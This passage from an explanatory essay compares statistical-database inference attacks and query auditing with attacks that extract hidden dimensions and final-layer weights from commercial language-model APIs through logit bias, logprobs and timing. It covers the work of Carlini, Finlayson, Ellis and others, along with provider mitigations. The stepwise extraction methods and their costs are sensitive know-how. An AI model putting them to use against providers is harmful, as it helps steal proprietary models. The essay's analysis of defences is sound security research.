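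The nearest equivalent is a limit on the bias, because B has to be large enough to move the hidden token into the results the API returns. OpenAI's maximum of 100 was large enough for most of the models and prompts that Carlini and colleagues studied. A much lower maximum would have prevented this comparison for the least likely tokens, but it would also have made the feature less useful for banning or forcing words.

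The logit-bias identity also has no equivalent of the requirement for 2k + 1 classes. Whether a database has a general tracker depends on its records, and a few databases have none. The identity follows from the softmax formula, so it holds for any model that uses softmax, whatever its weights.

### What OpenAI and Google changed

The owner of a statistical database can't ban trackers without banning ordinary questions, such as how much the men in a college earn. OpenAI had an easier fix. After Carlini and colleagues disclosed the leak, it stopped logit bias from affecting the top logprobs. A user in *Logit_bias does not work now*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, dated the change to March 3 and reported that the bias still influenced which token the model produced. Customers could therefore still encourage or discourage words, but they could no longer use the bias to bring a token into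 the list of top logprobs.

The change took away a feature that some customers found useful. The same user had been giving certain tokens a bias of 100 so that the API would return logprobs for only those tokens, and was looking for another way to do it. Banning requests that combine a bias with logprobs would also have blocked the comparison, but it would have removed more functionality.

Google also modified its API in response to the disclosure, and it has since stopped returning logprobs for its newer models. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a study of how well language models grade text, found that Gemini 2.5 Pro returned up to 20 logprobs per position and that Gemini 3.0 Pro and 3.1 Pro returned none. J_Kvt asked on Google's developer forum whether this was a bug, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, and was told it was working as intended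 for all 3.X models. The top 20 logprobs that Liu and colleagues listed for Gemini in April 2026 can therefore apply only to older versions.

OpenAI still offers logit bias on some models, but it has restricted logprobs further. According to *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence*, the maximum fell from 20 for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 to five for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which return logprobs only in some configurations. The maximum of 20 in OpenAI's general documentation may therefore be too high for the GPT-6 models that still return them. If logit bias affected those logprobs again, a limit of five would be no safer than it was in 2024.

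## Rank and the recovery of a model's final layer

Before OpenAI's fix, users could use logit bias to recover all the logits for a prompt, up to a constant added to every logit. By combining the logits from many prompts, they could learn much more, including the dimension of the hidden vector and most of the information in the final layer. This follows from linear algebra that database researchers were already using in 1982 to decide which totals a database owner could safely release.

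### The row-space test

Auditing a database originally meant reading its query logs by hand. Chin and Ozsoyoglu (1982), in *Auditing and Inference Control in Statistical Databases*, replaced this with a calculation. Their auditor writes each answered sum as a row of zeros and ones, with a one for every record in the query set. A user can add, subtract and scale the answers, and doing the same to the rows shows which records the result covers. The answers therefore expose a record when some combination of the rows has a one for that record and zeros everywhere else, as in the formula that exposed donor 1.

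*Auditing user queries in dynamic statistical databases* (Shieh and Lin, 1999) uses an example database of four students with scores of 82, 75, 71 and 83. Suppose a user asks for the combined scores of four different pairs.

| Query set | Row | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Students 1 and 2 | 1 1 0 0 | 157 |
| Students 1 and 3 | 1 0 1 0 | 153 |
| Students 2 and 4 | 0 1 0 1 | 158 |
| Students 3 and 4 | 0 0 1 1 | 154 |

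The four totals are not enough to find the four scores, because the last row equals the second plus the third minus the first. The user could have predicted the last total from the other three: 153 + 158 − 157 = 154. Only three of the rows are independent, so the table of rows has rank three. The totals don't reveal any individual student's score either, because all four totals would be the same if students 1 and 4 had each scored a point more and students 2 and 3 a point less.

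The total for students 2 and 3, which is 146, would reveal all four scores. Its row is 0 1 1 0. Adding the first two rows and subtracting this one leaves 2 0 0 0, so twice student 1's score is 157 + 153 − 146 = 164, and the score is 82. The other three scores then follow from the totals. An auditor would have to refuse this query, even though it covers two students like the others.

The auditor needs to store only the independent rows, and a database of L records can never have more than L of them, however many queries users make. Adam and Wortmann report that checking a new query takes time at most proportional to L². Choosing which queries to answer so that users get as much information as possible is much harder, and Chin and Ozsoyoglu proved that it is NP-complete.

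### The softmax bottleneck

A language model's logits contain the same kind of redundancy. In the toy model with the tokens "yes", "no" and "maybe", the final layer W has the rows (1, 1), (1, 0) and (1, −1). Suppose three prompts produce the hidden vectors (1, 1), (1, −1) and (3, 1). Multiplying W by each vector gives a table of logits.

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "yes" | 2 | 0 | 4 |
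| "no" | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| "maybe" | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The third column is twice the first plus the second, so the table has rank two. More prompts would add columns, but the rank would stay at two because the hidden vector has only two numbers.

Carlini and colleagues state the general rule as a lemma. Let d be the hidden dimension, V the size of the vocabulary, and Q the table with V rows and m columns that holds the logits from m prompts. Then

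rank(Q) ≤ d

and the two are equal if W has rank d and the hidden vectors from the m prompts span all d dimensions.

To prove this, put the m hidden vectors side by side in a matrix H, so that Q = W H. Every column of Q is then a combination of the d columns of W, so Q has at most d independent columns, which proves the inequality. For the equality, suppose W has rank d and H contains d independent hidden vectors. The columns of W are then independent, so W sends only the zero vector to zero and therefore maps independent hidden vectors to independent lists of logits. Q therefore has d independent columns.

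Researchers call this restriction the softmax bottleneck. A LLaMA model with a hidden dimension of 4,096 produces lists of 32,000 logits, but they all lie in a space of at most 4,096 dimensions. Finlayson and colleagues proved that the same limit applies to probabilities, under a suitable definition of adding and scaling them.

Logprobs don't show the common level of the logits, which lowers the rank by at most one. The rank does drop by one in the toy model, where the first column of W is all ones, but losing one dimension hardly matters in a model with thousands.

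### Reading the rank from rounded numbers

Computers round numbers, and a tiny rounding error can make dependent columns independent. The toy table would have rank three if its last entry were 2.01 instead of 2. Carlini and colleagues therefore used singular values, which measure how much each independent direction contributes to a table. In exact arithmetic, the rank is the number of nonzero singular values.

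The original toy table has singular values of about 5.91, 2.03 and 0. With the 2.01 entry, the third becomes about 0.0017. The second value is then roughly 1,200 times the third, while the first is only 2.9 times the second. The drop after the second value shows that two directions are real and the third comes from the error. Carlini and colleagues looked for the largest ratio between consecutive singular values and took its position as the hidden dimension.

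The first tests used models with public weights. For Pythia-1.4B, which has a hidden dimension of 2,048, the number of substantial singular values grew with each new prompt until it leveled off at about 2,048. The table shows the results for six models and the typical error in the recovered final layer after the change of coordinates that best matches it to the true one.

| Model | True hidden dimension | Measured | Error in the final layer |
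|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 757 | 0.0004 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 1,599 | 0.0006 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 2,047 | 0.00003 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 4,096 | 0.00004 |
| LLaMA 7B | 4,096 | 4,096 | 0.00008 |
| LLaMA 65B | 8,192 | 8,192 | 0.00005 |

For comparison, the weights of a randomly initialised model give an error of 0.02, which is between about 30 and 670 times as large.

GPT-2 Small is the only model with an error of more than one. To find out why, Carlini and colleagues examined its hidden vectors directly for 10,000 queries. At the model's default precision, the vectors spanned only 757 dimensions. In 64-bit arithmetic they spanned all 768, but about a dozen of the singular values were far smaller than the rest. The measurement was therefore correct about how many dimensions the model effectively used, which was fewer than the 768 it was designed with. In the terms of the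 lemma, the hidden vectors did not span all d dimensions after rounding.

The rank can also reveal which normalization method a model uses. Many language models adjust the hidden vector just before the final layer with either LayerNorm or RMSNorm. LayerNorm subtracts the average of the vector's entries, which removes one dimension, but models usually then add a fixed vector that restores it. Subtracting the average list of logits from every list cancels the fixed vector, so the measured dimension falls by one for a model with LayerNorm and stays the same for one with RMSNorm. Carlini and colleagues saw this difference in open models. Their test did not misclassify Gopher-7B as a LayerNorm model, even though it combines RMSNorm with added fixed vectors.

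### Two unknown factors

A user who has the table Q knows the product W H but neither of its factors. For any invertible matrix G with d rows and d columns,

Q = W H = (W G)(G⁻¹ H)

so W G explains the table exactly as well as W does. In the toy model, doubling the first column of W gives the rows (2, 1), (2, 0) and (2, −1). Halving the first number in each hidden vector turns (1, 1) into (0.5, 1), and the logits are still 2, 1 and 0.

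A better algorithm could not remove this ambiguity entirely. Carlini and colleagues proved that for any model with a standard transformer design, there is another with a different final layer and the same output for every prompt, because its earlier layers compensate for the change. If the model uses LayerNorm or RMSNorm, their construction works only when G is a rotation or reflection, which leaves roughly d²/2 free numbers instead of d². They had no efficient way to use this restriction, so their practical method leaves all d² undetermined. They also suggest that if the weights are stored in 4 or 8 bits, this might identify the true matrix, since most choices of G would give values that the format can't represent, but finding the right G is NP-hard in general.

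The ambiguity is small compared with what the method recovers. LLaMA 7B's final layer contains 32,000 × 4,096, or about 131 million, numbers. G contains about 17 million, so the table determines roughly 114 million of the layer's 131 million degrees of freedom.

The auditor of the students' scores faces an easier problem, because the auditor knows the zeros and ones in each row. Adam and Wortmann cite Denning's observation that a user solving for a record must know exactly which records each answer covers, and add that users rarely know this in practice. An API user doesn't know the equivalent coefficients either, because the hidden vectors are secret. But each prompt yields thousands of logits, all computed with the same W, so the user can factor the table without knowing H.

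As a result, the test for a compromised record has no direct equivalent here. No amount of this data reveals an individual weight of W, because its value depends on G. But every W G has the same number of independent columns, spanning the same space, so the table does reveal the hidden dimension and that space.

### The results for OpenAI's models

Carlini and colleagues then measured five of the models OpenAI was selling on January 1, 2024. These were the only production models for which they had advance permission.

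| Model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding it | Cost of the final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five dimensions were correct. The researchers published the first three because OpenAI had retired those models, and withheld the other two at OpenAI's request. They recovered the final layers of ada and babbage, with errors of 0.0005 and 0.0007. For the other three models, they only estimated the cost of recovering the layer, to keep those weights secure.

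After the attack, the researchers deleted all the data from it. They thought of the LayerNorm test after deleting the GPT-3.5 logprobs, so they could run it only on ada and babbage. Both models appeared to use LayerNorm. The researchers disclosed the attack to every provider they knew to be vulnerable, and waited for the affected companies to put mitigations in place before publishing.

OpenAI's confirmation makes this unusually strong evidence. Attacks on secret models are normally hard to check because nobody outside the company knows the right answer. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning the layer. They considered the result important because nobody had previously extracted any precise information about a deployed transformer's weights, and because the layer might help with other attacks.

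### The output space as a signature

Finlayson and colleagues studied the same leak at the same time and also estimated the size of gpt-3.5-turbo, using a January 2024 version. They collected nearly 6,000 lists of probabilities and found that the singular values dropped somewhere between positions 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the true dimension was 4,096, because designers traditionally choose powers of two, and that errors had inflated the measurement. For example, 504 corrupted lists could make a 4,096-dimensional model appear to have 4,600 dimensions.

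The explanation is plausible, since corrupted lists can raise the rank but not lower it. But the argument from powers of two is weak, because some models have other widths, such as babbage-002 with 1,536 dimensions and GPT-2 XL with 1,600. Finlayson and colleagues also inferred that the model probably had about 7 billion active parameters, like most known transformers with a width of 4,096. That estimate depends on their guess of 4,096 being right and on the model having typical proportions.

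"Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information" made a more original contribution by using the space of a model's possible outputs, called its image, to identify the model. Two models with the same hidden dimension almost always have different images. In a test on Pythia-70M, a list of logits from one stage of training fitted the image from that stage but not those from the stages just before and after it. A customer could use this to check which model an API is running without knowing the full prompt.

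The image can also help distinguish types of update. If a company changes its system prompt, the hidden vectors change but W does not, so the logits change but stay in the same image. Retraining the whole model changes W and therefore the image. LoRA, a form of training that takes fewer resources, adds a low-rank matrix to the existing weights, and Finlayson and colleagues suggest that the resulting change to the image would also have low rank. They left an efficient test for this to future work.

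| Change in logits | Change in image | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | No update |
| Yes | No | New system prompt, or training that left the final layer alone |
| Yes | Low-rank | LoRA update |
| Yes | Full | Retraining of the whole model |

An auditor could also catch a company that sells access to an open model whose licence forbids commercial use. A match would be strong evidence, but a mismatch would prove little, because the company could change the image by training the model slightly further.

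Knowing the image also reduces the number of requests needed to obtain later lists of logits. Just as two logits determine the third in the toy model, d suitable logits determine all the others in a model with d dimensions. For a model like gpt-3.5-turbo, Finlayson and colleagues estimate that the number of requests per list falls from 25,000 to about 800. One user could pay to find the image and share it with everyone else, so a limit on each user's requests would not fully protect later lists.

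The two teams drew different conclusions from the same leak. Carlini and colleagues treated it as a vulnerability and proposed defences. Finlayson and colleagues thought the benefits to customers outweighed the harm to companies, and saw no need for providers to change their APIs. I think the second team's case is strongest for detecting updates, because customers often have no other way to check whether a model has changed. But companies could also provide this information without exposing the final layer, for example by publishing a version history.

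A company can also address the leak by changing the model itself. Carlini and colleagues suggest splitting the final layer in two, with a nonlinear step in between and an intermediate vector longer than the vocabulary. The logits would then no longer be confined to d dimensions, but the extra layer would be very large. A less demanding option is to add decoy dimensions to a finished model and fill them with random noise, weak enough not to affect the answers noticeably but strong enough to show up in the singular values. In their demonstration, this made GPT-2 Small look like a model with 1,024 dimensions. The noise hides the true size but doesn't remove the original structure from the logits.

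### Beyond the final layer

Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend their method to a second layer. The final layer is unusually exposed because it only multiplies the hidden vector by a matrix, which limits the rank of the table of logits. Earlier layers also apply nonlinear functions, so their outputs need not lie in a low-dimensional space, and a table of them doesn't factor in the same way.

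Researchers had already recovered entire networks of a simpler kind, which use an activation function called ReLU that replaces negative numbers with zero. The earlier neuron with weights of 2 and 3 is an example. Its output is flat for negative inputs and rises with a slope of 6 for positive ones, so the bend shows where the neuron switches on and the change in slope gives the product of its weights. According to *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025), one of the main reasons such networks can be extracted efficiently is that they are linear between bends.

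*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (Shi and Fu, 2026) reviews this work. Early attacks recovered networks of the size used to recognise handwritten digits. A later attack used a faster method of determining the signs of the weights to recover a ReLU network with 1.2 million parameters. Other work extended the theory to GELU and SiLU, smoother activation functions common in language models.

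None of this transferred directly to a commercial language model. The attacks on ReLU networks measure slopes by changing the input by tiny amounts, but an API user has to send tokens, which are discrete and can't be changed that way. Carlini and colleagues also list attention, normalisation, the much greater size of language models and the limited precision of API outputs as obstacles.

In 2026, Shi and Fu overcame several of these obstacles under laboratory conditions. They studied the gated feed-forward blocks used in many current language models, in which each unit multiplies two learned quantities. They assumed that the attacker could send any vector directly into one block and see its exact output. For blocks from six layers of a Qwen model, running in high precision, the median error was below 0.001%, although the test covered only 128 of each block's outputs. In four tests with less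 precise arithmetic, which also included other models, median errors ranged from 0.3% to 4.6%, and none of the tests recovered every stored weight exactly.

In *Provably Learning Attention with Queries*, Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues (2026) proved that an attacker who can choose the input vectors and see the numerical output of a single attention head, the simplest form of attention, can recover the head exactly with a number of queries proportional to d². When the input has two vectors, a single weight determines how the head divides its attention between them, and inverting a simple function turns that weight into a linear equation for the hidden parameters.

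With several attention heads, different parameters can produce identical outputs, so exact recovery is impossible in general. According to *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* (2026), heads that score the tokens in the same way act as one, and an attacker can recover only the sum of their contributions.

Zheng, Chen and Dong (2026) later recovered a complete block, with attention, normalisation and a feed-forward network, in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of a Single Full Transformer Block under Finite Precision*. Their largest example had 1,049,088 parameters and a width of 256. At this width, the attack needed 0.26 to 0.47 queries per parameter, and each query returned a vector of 256 numbers. The recovered blocks matched the originals almost perfectly in 64-bit arithmetic and to within about 0.8% in the least precise 16-bit format.

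These blocks were artificial, however, and had no position encoding. The attacker also knew their architecture, could choose any vectors as inputs and saw each block's output directly. Zheng and colleagues describe another attack, by Lin and colleagues, that recovers several layers at once and handles rotary position encoding. But it was tested only on small artificial models, and it requires very precise hidden vectors for every position in the text.

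Researchers with this kind of access can therefore now recover more than one transformer layer. But users of a commercial API can't send arbitrary vectors into a block in the middle of a model, and they see the block's output only after later layers have transformed it. Shi and Fu write that obtaining a block's responses from the model's final outputs is still an unsolved problem.

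## Limits on queries and on combinations of features

A tracker works because the system answers two queries about almost the same people. A database owner can respond with an overlap restriction, which limits how many records two queries may share. Companies that sell access to language models have similarly restricted which API features customers can use together. Most of these limits make a secret harder to recover but don't fully protect it.

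### The overlap theorem

Suppose the owner of the donation database lets any two queries share at most one donor. Users can still get all nine totals for industry, political leaning and favouritism. The system then refuses all three regional totals because they overlap too much with earlier queries. For example, the Northeast total shares donors 4 and 5 with the sugar total. The nine permitted totals don't reveal anyone's donation, because they would all stay the same if donors 1, 5 and 9 had each given $1,000 more and donors 2, 6 and 7 had each given $1,000 less. A similar change shows the same for donors 3, 4 and 8.

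In a larger database, a user can often find enough permitted queries to learn a value anyway. Dobkin and colleagues proved a minimum for how many this takes. If each query sums k records, two queries share at most r records, and the user knows l values beforehand, then learning a new value takes at least

1 + (k − (l + 1)) / r

queries.

The proof is a counting argument. To isolate one value, the user adds and subtracts multiples of the answers until every other unknown value cancels. A value that appears in only one answer can't cancel, so every unknown value except the target has to appear in at least two. The first query covers k records. At most l of these are already known and one is the target, so at least k − (l + 1) of them must appear in later queries. Each later query can repeat at most r records from the first, so the user needs at least (k − (l + 1)) / r more queries.

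With k = 100, r = 10 and l = 0, the formula gives 1 + 99/10 = 10.9, so the user needs at least 11 queries. A user who already knows 50 values needs at least 6.

The number of queries needed can be higher than the formula's minimum. Suppose each query covers three of the four students with scores of 82, 75, 71 and 83, and two queries may share two students. The formula gives a minimum of two queries, but Dobkin and colleagues found that this case takes four. To find the fourth student's score, the user adds the three totals that include it, subtracts twice the total that doesn't, and divides by three, which gives (240 + 236 + 229 − 2 × 228) / 3 = 83.

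Dobkin and colleagues also constructed sets of queries that succeed under much tighter restrictions. With k = 100 and r = 10, a user who knows nine values needs at least ten queries to learn a tenth value, and their construction does it in 19 if the database has at least 1,000 records.

Small databases are safe under these limits, but only because they can answer so few queries. When k is 100 and r is 10, the second query has to bring in at least 90 new records, the third at least 80, and so on. Ten queries therefore need at least 100 + 90 + … + 10 = 550 records. A database with fewer records can never answer the 11 queries that a compromise requires, but it also limits honest users to fewer than ten answers.

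### The cost to honest users

Adam and Wortmann point out that overlap restrictions also prevent a large database from publishing statistics for both a group and part of that group, such as all patients and the patients undergoing a particular treatment. Publishing a total for the whole database would be worse, because every later query would overlap with it completely.

The system also has to store each user's past queries and compare every new query with all of them. Each comparison takes time proportional to the size of the database. Even then, two users can each stay within the limit and pool their answers.

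Adam and Wortmann conclude that, for typical values of k and r, the minimum number of queries needed is not a practical hindrance, and that exact disclosure remains possible unless the owner severely restricts the number of queries. The example of 11 queries supports this conclusion, since an ordinary analyst might run that many in a morning.

### Restrictions on API features

An API provider has no query sets to compare, but it can control which features work together. In 2023, OpenAI stopped customers from combining logprobs with "echo", a setting that made the API repeat the prompt in its reply, but still allowed each feature alone. Together, the two had given customers logprobs for every position in the prompt as well as for the generated text. Carlini and colleagues explain that one long request could then have revealed logits at many positions, which would have made their attack cheaper.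 They don't give OpenAI's reason, but they cite the ban as a precedent for one of their own proposals, to let customers use logit bias or logprobs but not both.

| Limit | Reason for it | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Show fewer tokens (a lower K) | Each request reveals fewer logits | The attack still works, with more requests |
| Allow logit bias or logprobs, but not both | The attack is about ten times cheaper with both | A slower attack needs only logit bias |
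| Remove logit bias | The attack depends on it | Customers use it to control the output or to imitate fine-tuning |
| Replace logit bias with a list of banned tokens | Customers can still block words, but the attack fails | Customers lose the other uses of logit bias |
| Cap the number of biased requests per prompt | The attack needs many logits from the same prompt | The provider has to track every customer's requests |

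Lowering K gives little protection. Carlini and colleagues' calculation for K = 1 works even if customers can only choose a bias of 0 or −1, a limit they considered much stricter than any practical API would set. A negative bias on a hidden token shrinks its term in the softmax denominator, so the top token becomes slightly more likely. In the toy model, a bias of −1 on "maybe" raises the probability of "yes" from 0.665 to 0.705. The size of the increase depends on the original probability of "maybe".

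The cap on biased requests is the closest equivalent of an overlap restriction because it depends on what a customer has already asked. Measuring the rank of a table of logits requires at least as many logits per prompt as the hidden dimension. At five logits per request, a cap of 819 biased requests would allow 4,095 logits, which is too few to measure a dimension of 4,096 but enough to measure a smaller one.

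Carlini and colleagues see several problems with such a cap. If the provider based it on the model's true hidden dimension, the cap would reveal that dimension. The provider would also have to keep a record of all past requests. Because one person can open many accounts, the provider would need to pool the records of all its customers, which creates a privacy risk.

Removing logprobs altogether also deprives customers of a signal they use to judge how confident a model is. In *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer asks whether logprobs will return and what else could provide a confidence score. Another user replies that no OpenAI reasoning model has offered them since o1-preview. According to an error message quoted in another thread on the forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, reasoning models don't support logprobs. OpenAI may have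 left them out for reasons other than security.

OpenAI does not appear to have adopted the ban on using logit bias and logprobs together. Its reference page lists both as settings for the same request, and neither description includes such a rule. OpenAI's fix stopped the bias from affecting the top logprobs, which made a ban less necessary.

### The price of hiding logprobs

A user who can bias tokens can learn their logits without seeing any logprobs. If the model always chooses the token with the highest logit, the smallest bias that makes it switch to another token equals the gap between the two logits. Searching for that bias takes many requests, but Carlini and colleagues found that biasing many tokens at once makes the search much faster. The table compares their methods, all of which use logit bias.

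| What the API shows | Bits of precision | Queries per logit |
|---|---|---|
| The top five logprobs | 23.0 | 0.25 |
| The top logprob | 6.1 | 1.0 |
| The chosen token only, one bias at a time | 7.2 | 10.0 |
| The chosen token only, best method | 18.0 | 3.7 |

Hiding the logprobs multiplies the number of queries by about 15 and reduces the precision from 23 bits to 18. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, one list of logits takes 370,000 queries instead of 25,000.

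Finding the hidden dimension of gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 cost $800 with logprobs. Without them, it would have cost about $12,000 if costs rose in proportion to queries, which might deter a curious student but probably not a competitor.

Assuming each reply names one of the tokens a customer has biased, better methods could not have reduced the number of queries much further. OpenAI let customers bias up to 300 tokens, so such a reply carries at most log2(300), or about 8.2, bits of information. Carlini and colleagues calculated from this that recovering logits to 18 bits of precision takes at least three queries per logit, close to the 3.7 they achieved.

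The calculation assumes that the logits are independent and spread evenly over a known range, which the researchers call unrealistic. A user who knows the model's image can calculate most of the logits from the others, so the true minimum for a whole list may be much lower.

OpenAI's fix left this slower method available, because the bias still influenced which token the model chose. Such an interface can also leak a model's final layer. In October 2026, Chen and Gong recovered the final layer of a small model, up to a change of coordinates, using only the tokens it chose under different biases. The model had a vocabulary of 512 tokens and a hidden dimension of 64, so the experiment shows that the leak exists but not what it would cost to exploit on a commercial model. The attack also required the same logits every time for the same input, which a busy service may not provide.

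Databases have a similar weakness, even when they release only medians, which might seem safer than sums because a median depends on only one of the values it covers. Dobkin and colleagues proved that if all the values are different and users can request the median of any 101 records, they can learn one record's value with at most 155 queries.

### Why rules for single requests are not enough

Dobkin and colleagues explain that a database can't judge each query separately, because an answer that is harmless by itself may complete a calculation the user began several queries ago. They contrast this with an operating system, which can decide whether someone may read a file without considering which other files that person has read.

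Most of the API limits apply to each request separately. Under a top-five rule, a user needs 25,000 requests to recover the logits of all 100,000 tokens, and every request follows the rule. A stricter rule only increases the number of requests needed.

If each reply carries at most b bits of information about a secret, then m replies carry at most m × b bits. A provider can keep this total low by making b zero or by limiting m. A rule about single requests does not limit m, so it protects the secret only if each reply carries no information about it. Returning just the name of a chosen token already breaks this condition, because the name carries 8.2 bits.

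Limiting m is also hard, because a commercial API handles a huge number of legitimate requests, and a cap low enough to protect the final layer might stop ordinary customers from working. Carlini and colleagues suggest looking for suspicious patterns instead, although they warn that attackers have often evaded such detection. An overlap restriction takes past queries into account but compares them only in pairs, while the calculation that reveals a value may need a dozen answers.

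### NightVision: one logprob per token

Without logit bias, an attacker can't choose which tokens to compare. In 2024, Finlayson and colleagues wrote that removing the feature would be effective, because there was no known way to recover a full list of probabilities without it. They warned that removing it could seriously reduce the API's usefulness.

In July 2026, Ellis and colleagues showed that an API that returns only the logprob of each token the model chooses can still reveal some of the model's design. Their method, NightVision, combines these logprobs with response times to estimate the model's hidden dimension, depth (number of layers) and parameter count.

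NightVision finds the hidden dimension from the rank of a table of logprobs, as the earlier attacks did. The table must have a value for every token under every prompt and include more tokens than the hidden dimension, but it doesn't have to cover the whole vocabulary. An attacker without logit bias sees a token's logprob only when the model outputs that token. NightVision therefore samples a huge number of answers to many prompts, then keeps only the tokens that appeared under every prompt it retains.

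Waiting for unlikely tokens makes the method very expensive. Ellis and colleagues found that it needed more than 200 billion tokens for models with billions of parameters. At a hypothetical price of $1 per million tokens, that would cost more than $200,000. Their largest runs used about 800 billion tokens, with a million samples for each of 20,000 prompts.

NightVision's singular values are also harder to interpret. They decline gradually, whereas those obtained with logit bias drop sharply at the hidden dimension, so an algorithm has to estimate which values reflect real structure and which come from rounding errors. Ellis and colleagues rounded each estimate up to a multiple of 128 because most designers choose such widths.

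They tested the method on 32 open models with between 135 million and 30 billion parameters. The average error in the hidden dimension was 23%. The estimate was exact for four models and within 10% for 12. The average error was only 9% for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The worst errors were between 49% and 64%. For Llama 3.1 8B, one of the difficult cases, even the largest budget was too small to reveal the full dimension of 4,096.

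### Estimating depth from response time

For depth, NightVision measures how long a model takes to produce the first token after a very long prompt. In each layer of a standard transformer, attention compares the tokens in the prompt with one another, so the work for long prompts grows roughly with the square of their length. Ellis and colleagues model the response time as

T ≈ β L ℓ² d + α

where L is the depth, ℓ is the length of the prompt, and d is the hidden dimension. The constants β and α depend mainly on the hardware and software. The researchers estimated both from models of known size, then used the measured times and the estimate of d to calculate L.

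They then calculated the parameter count by assuming the model had a common transformer design. This step requires the proportions of the model's internal parts, which they looked up for the tests where available and otherwise set to typical values. An attacker would have to guess these proportions for a secret model, so the attacker's errors may be larger than the published ones.

An error in d partly cancels out in the parameter count because it causes an opposite error in the estimated depth L. Most of the parameters are in the layers, and the number of parameters there is roughly proportional to L × d². If the estimate of d is 20% too low, the timing formula makes L 25% too high, so the parameter count for the layers is 20% too low. With the correct depth, it would be 36% too low.

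For models with at least 3 billion parameters, the average errors in depth and parameter count were about 53% when the researchers assumed an accurate hidden dimension. In a separate comparison of larger models that used NightVision's own estimates throughout, the average errors were about 40% for the hidden dimension, 25% for depth and 65% for the parameter count. The depth error was lower here, presumably because the comparison covered different models, so neither depth figure is very reliable. An error of 65% for a 10-billion-parameter model would mean an estimate of 3.5 or 16.5 billion, which still gives a competitor a rough idea of its size. For models below 3 billion parameters, errors often exceeded 100%.

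The timing measurements need about 10 million tokens, a tiny fraction of the total budget. A larger budget barely improved the results for larger models. The method worked about as well when the researchers calibrated it on one type of Nvidia processor and tested it on another.

But these conditions were favourable, because the researchers ran the models themselves and sent one request at a time, while a commercial service handles many customers at once. They acknowledge not having tested the timing estimates in a range of serving environments. Model design matters too. The Qwen 3.5 models needed a different value of β because many of their layers use a form of attention whose cost doesn't grow with the square of the prompt length.

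### Which limits closed a channel

Ellis and colleagues calculate that NightVision uses between 12 and 190 times as many tokens as the attack by Carlini and colleagues that needs logit bias and the top logprob. These figures probably understate the advantage of having logit bias, because they include only cases in which NightVision came within 30% of the true hidden dimension, while the earlier attacks usually found it almost exactly.

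| What the API still offers | Full list of logits | Hidden dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Logit bias and the top logprob | Four times as many queries as with five logprobs, and less precise | Recoverable at a higher price |
| Logit bias, but no logprobs that it affects | About 15 times as many queries | Recoverable at a higher price |
| One logprob per token, but no logit bias | No method in these studies | Rough estimate for 12 to 190 times as many tokens |
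| Neither logprobs nor logit bias | No method in these studies | Timing alone gives only depth × hidden dimension |

Removing logit bias therefore blocked the most important source of leaked information. None of these studies recovers a complete list of logits without logit bias, and NightVision does not recover the final layer. Finlayson and colleagues were right about full lists of probabilities, but finding the hidden dimension turned out to require much less information. Lowering K, banning combinations of features, and hiding logprobs while keeping logit bias all made attacks more expensive but did not prevent them.

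Removing both features goes further, and GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 come close to this. The first half of NightVision would not work without logprobs. The two models' fixed temperature also matters, because Carlini and colleagues warned that an unrestricted temperature setting might offer another way to learn about logits. Customers who need logprobs have to use other models, which remain more exposed.

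Even an API that returns only text reveals something about a model's size. Ellis and colleagues describe a method by Li (2026) for estimating a model's parameter count from how many obscure factual questions it answers correctly, using open models of known size for comparison. No restriction on logprobs or logit bias would prevent this, because the method relies on the knowledge that customers are paying for.

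## Auditing the history of queries

Query auditing checks the whole history of answers, not just single requests or pairs of them. An offline audit checks whether the answers users already have reveal a secret. An online audit runs before each answer is given and checks whether that answer, combined with earlier ones, would reveal a secret. In the lecture slides *Query Auditing*, Shmatikov describes offline auditing as detecting breaches after the fact and online auditing as preventing them.

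In the database of four students, suppose a user already has the total score for students 1 and 2 and the total for students 1 and 3. If the user also gets the total for students 2 and 3, they can work out all three students' scores. An online audit would refuse that last query. An offline audit run the next morning would find the leak too late to prevent it.

An online audit has to finish while the user waits, and its refusals can reveal something about the data. An offline audit can take longer, and the owner can choose how thorough to make it. Motwani, Nabar and Thomas (2008), in *Auditing SQL Queries*, studied how to check a batch of past queries against a part of the database that should have stayed confidential. They compared several definitions of a suspicious batch, which differ in how reliably they catch disclosures and how much computation they need.

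### What an auditor has to store

An auditor needs an up-to-date log of every query each user has made. In return, honest users get exact answers, with no added noise.

For sum queries, the auditor can store only the independent rows of the row-space test. With 10,000 records, that means up to 10,000 rows of 10,000 entries, or 100 million entries per user. Checking a new query can take a similar number of steps. Adam and Wortmann concluded in 1989 that the method suited only small databases. Even today, a national database of 100 million people could need 10^16 entries per user.

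Auditing takes less computation when users can ask only certain kinds of queries. Adam and Wortmann describe a faster method for range sums, which cover an unbroken run of records, such as everyone aged 30 to 40 in a list sorted by age. As long as there are fewer queries than records, each query takes time proportional to the number of records, L. After that, the t-th query takes time proportional to t log L.

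The row-space test also detects only exact disclosure. If an owner wants to stop users from narrowing a salary down to a small range, the auditor has to consider the answers themselves and any limits on the values. According to *An Efficient Online Auditing Approach to Limit Private Data Disclosure*, existing methods take too much time and memory to do this when users can ask for arbitrary statistics.

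### When exact auditing becomes too hard

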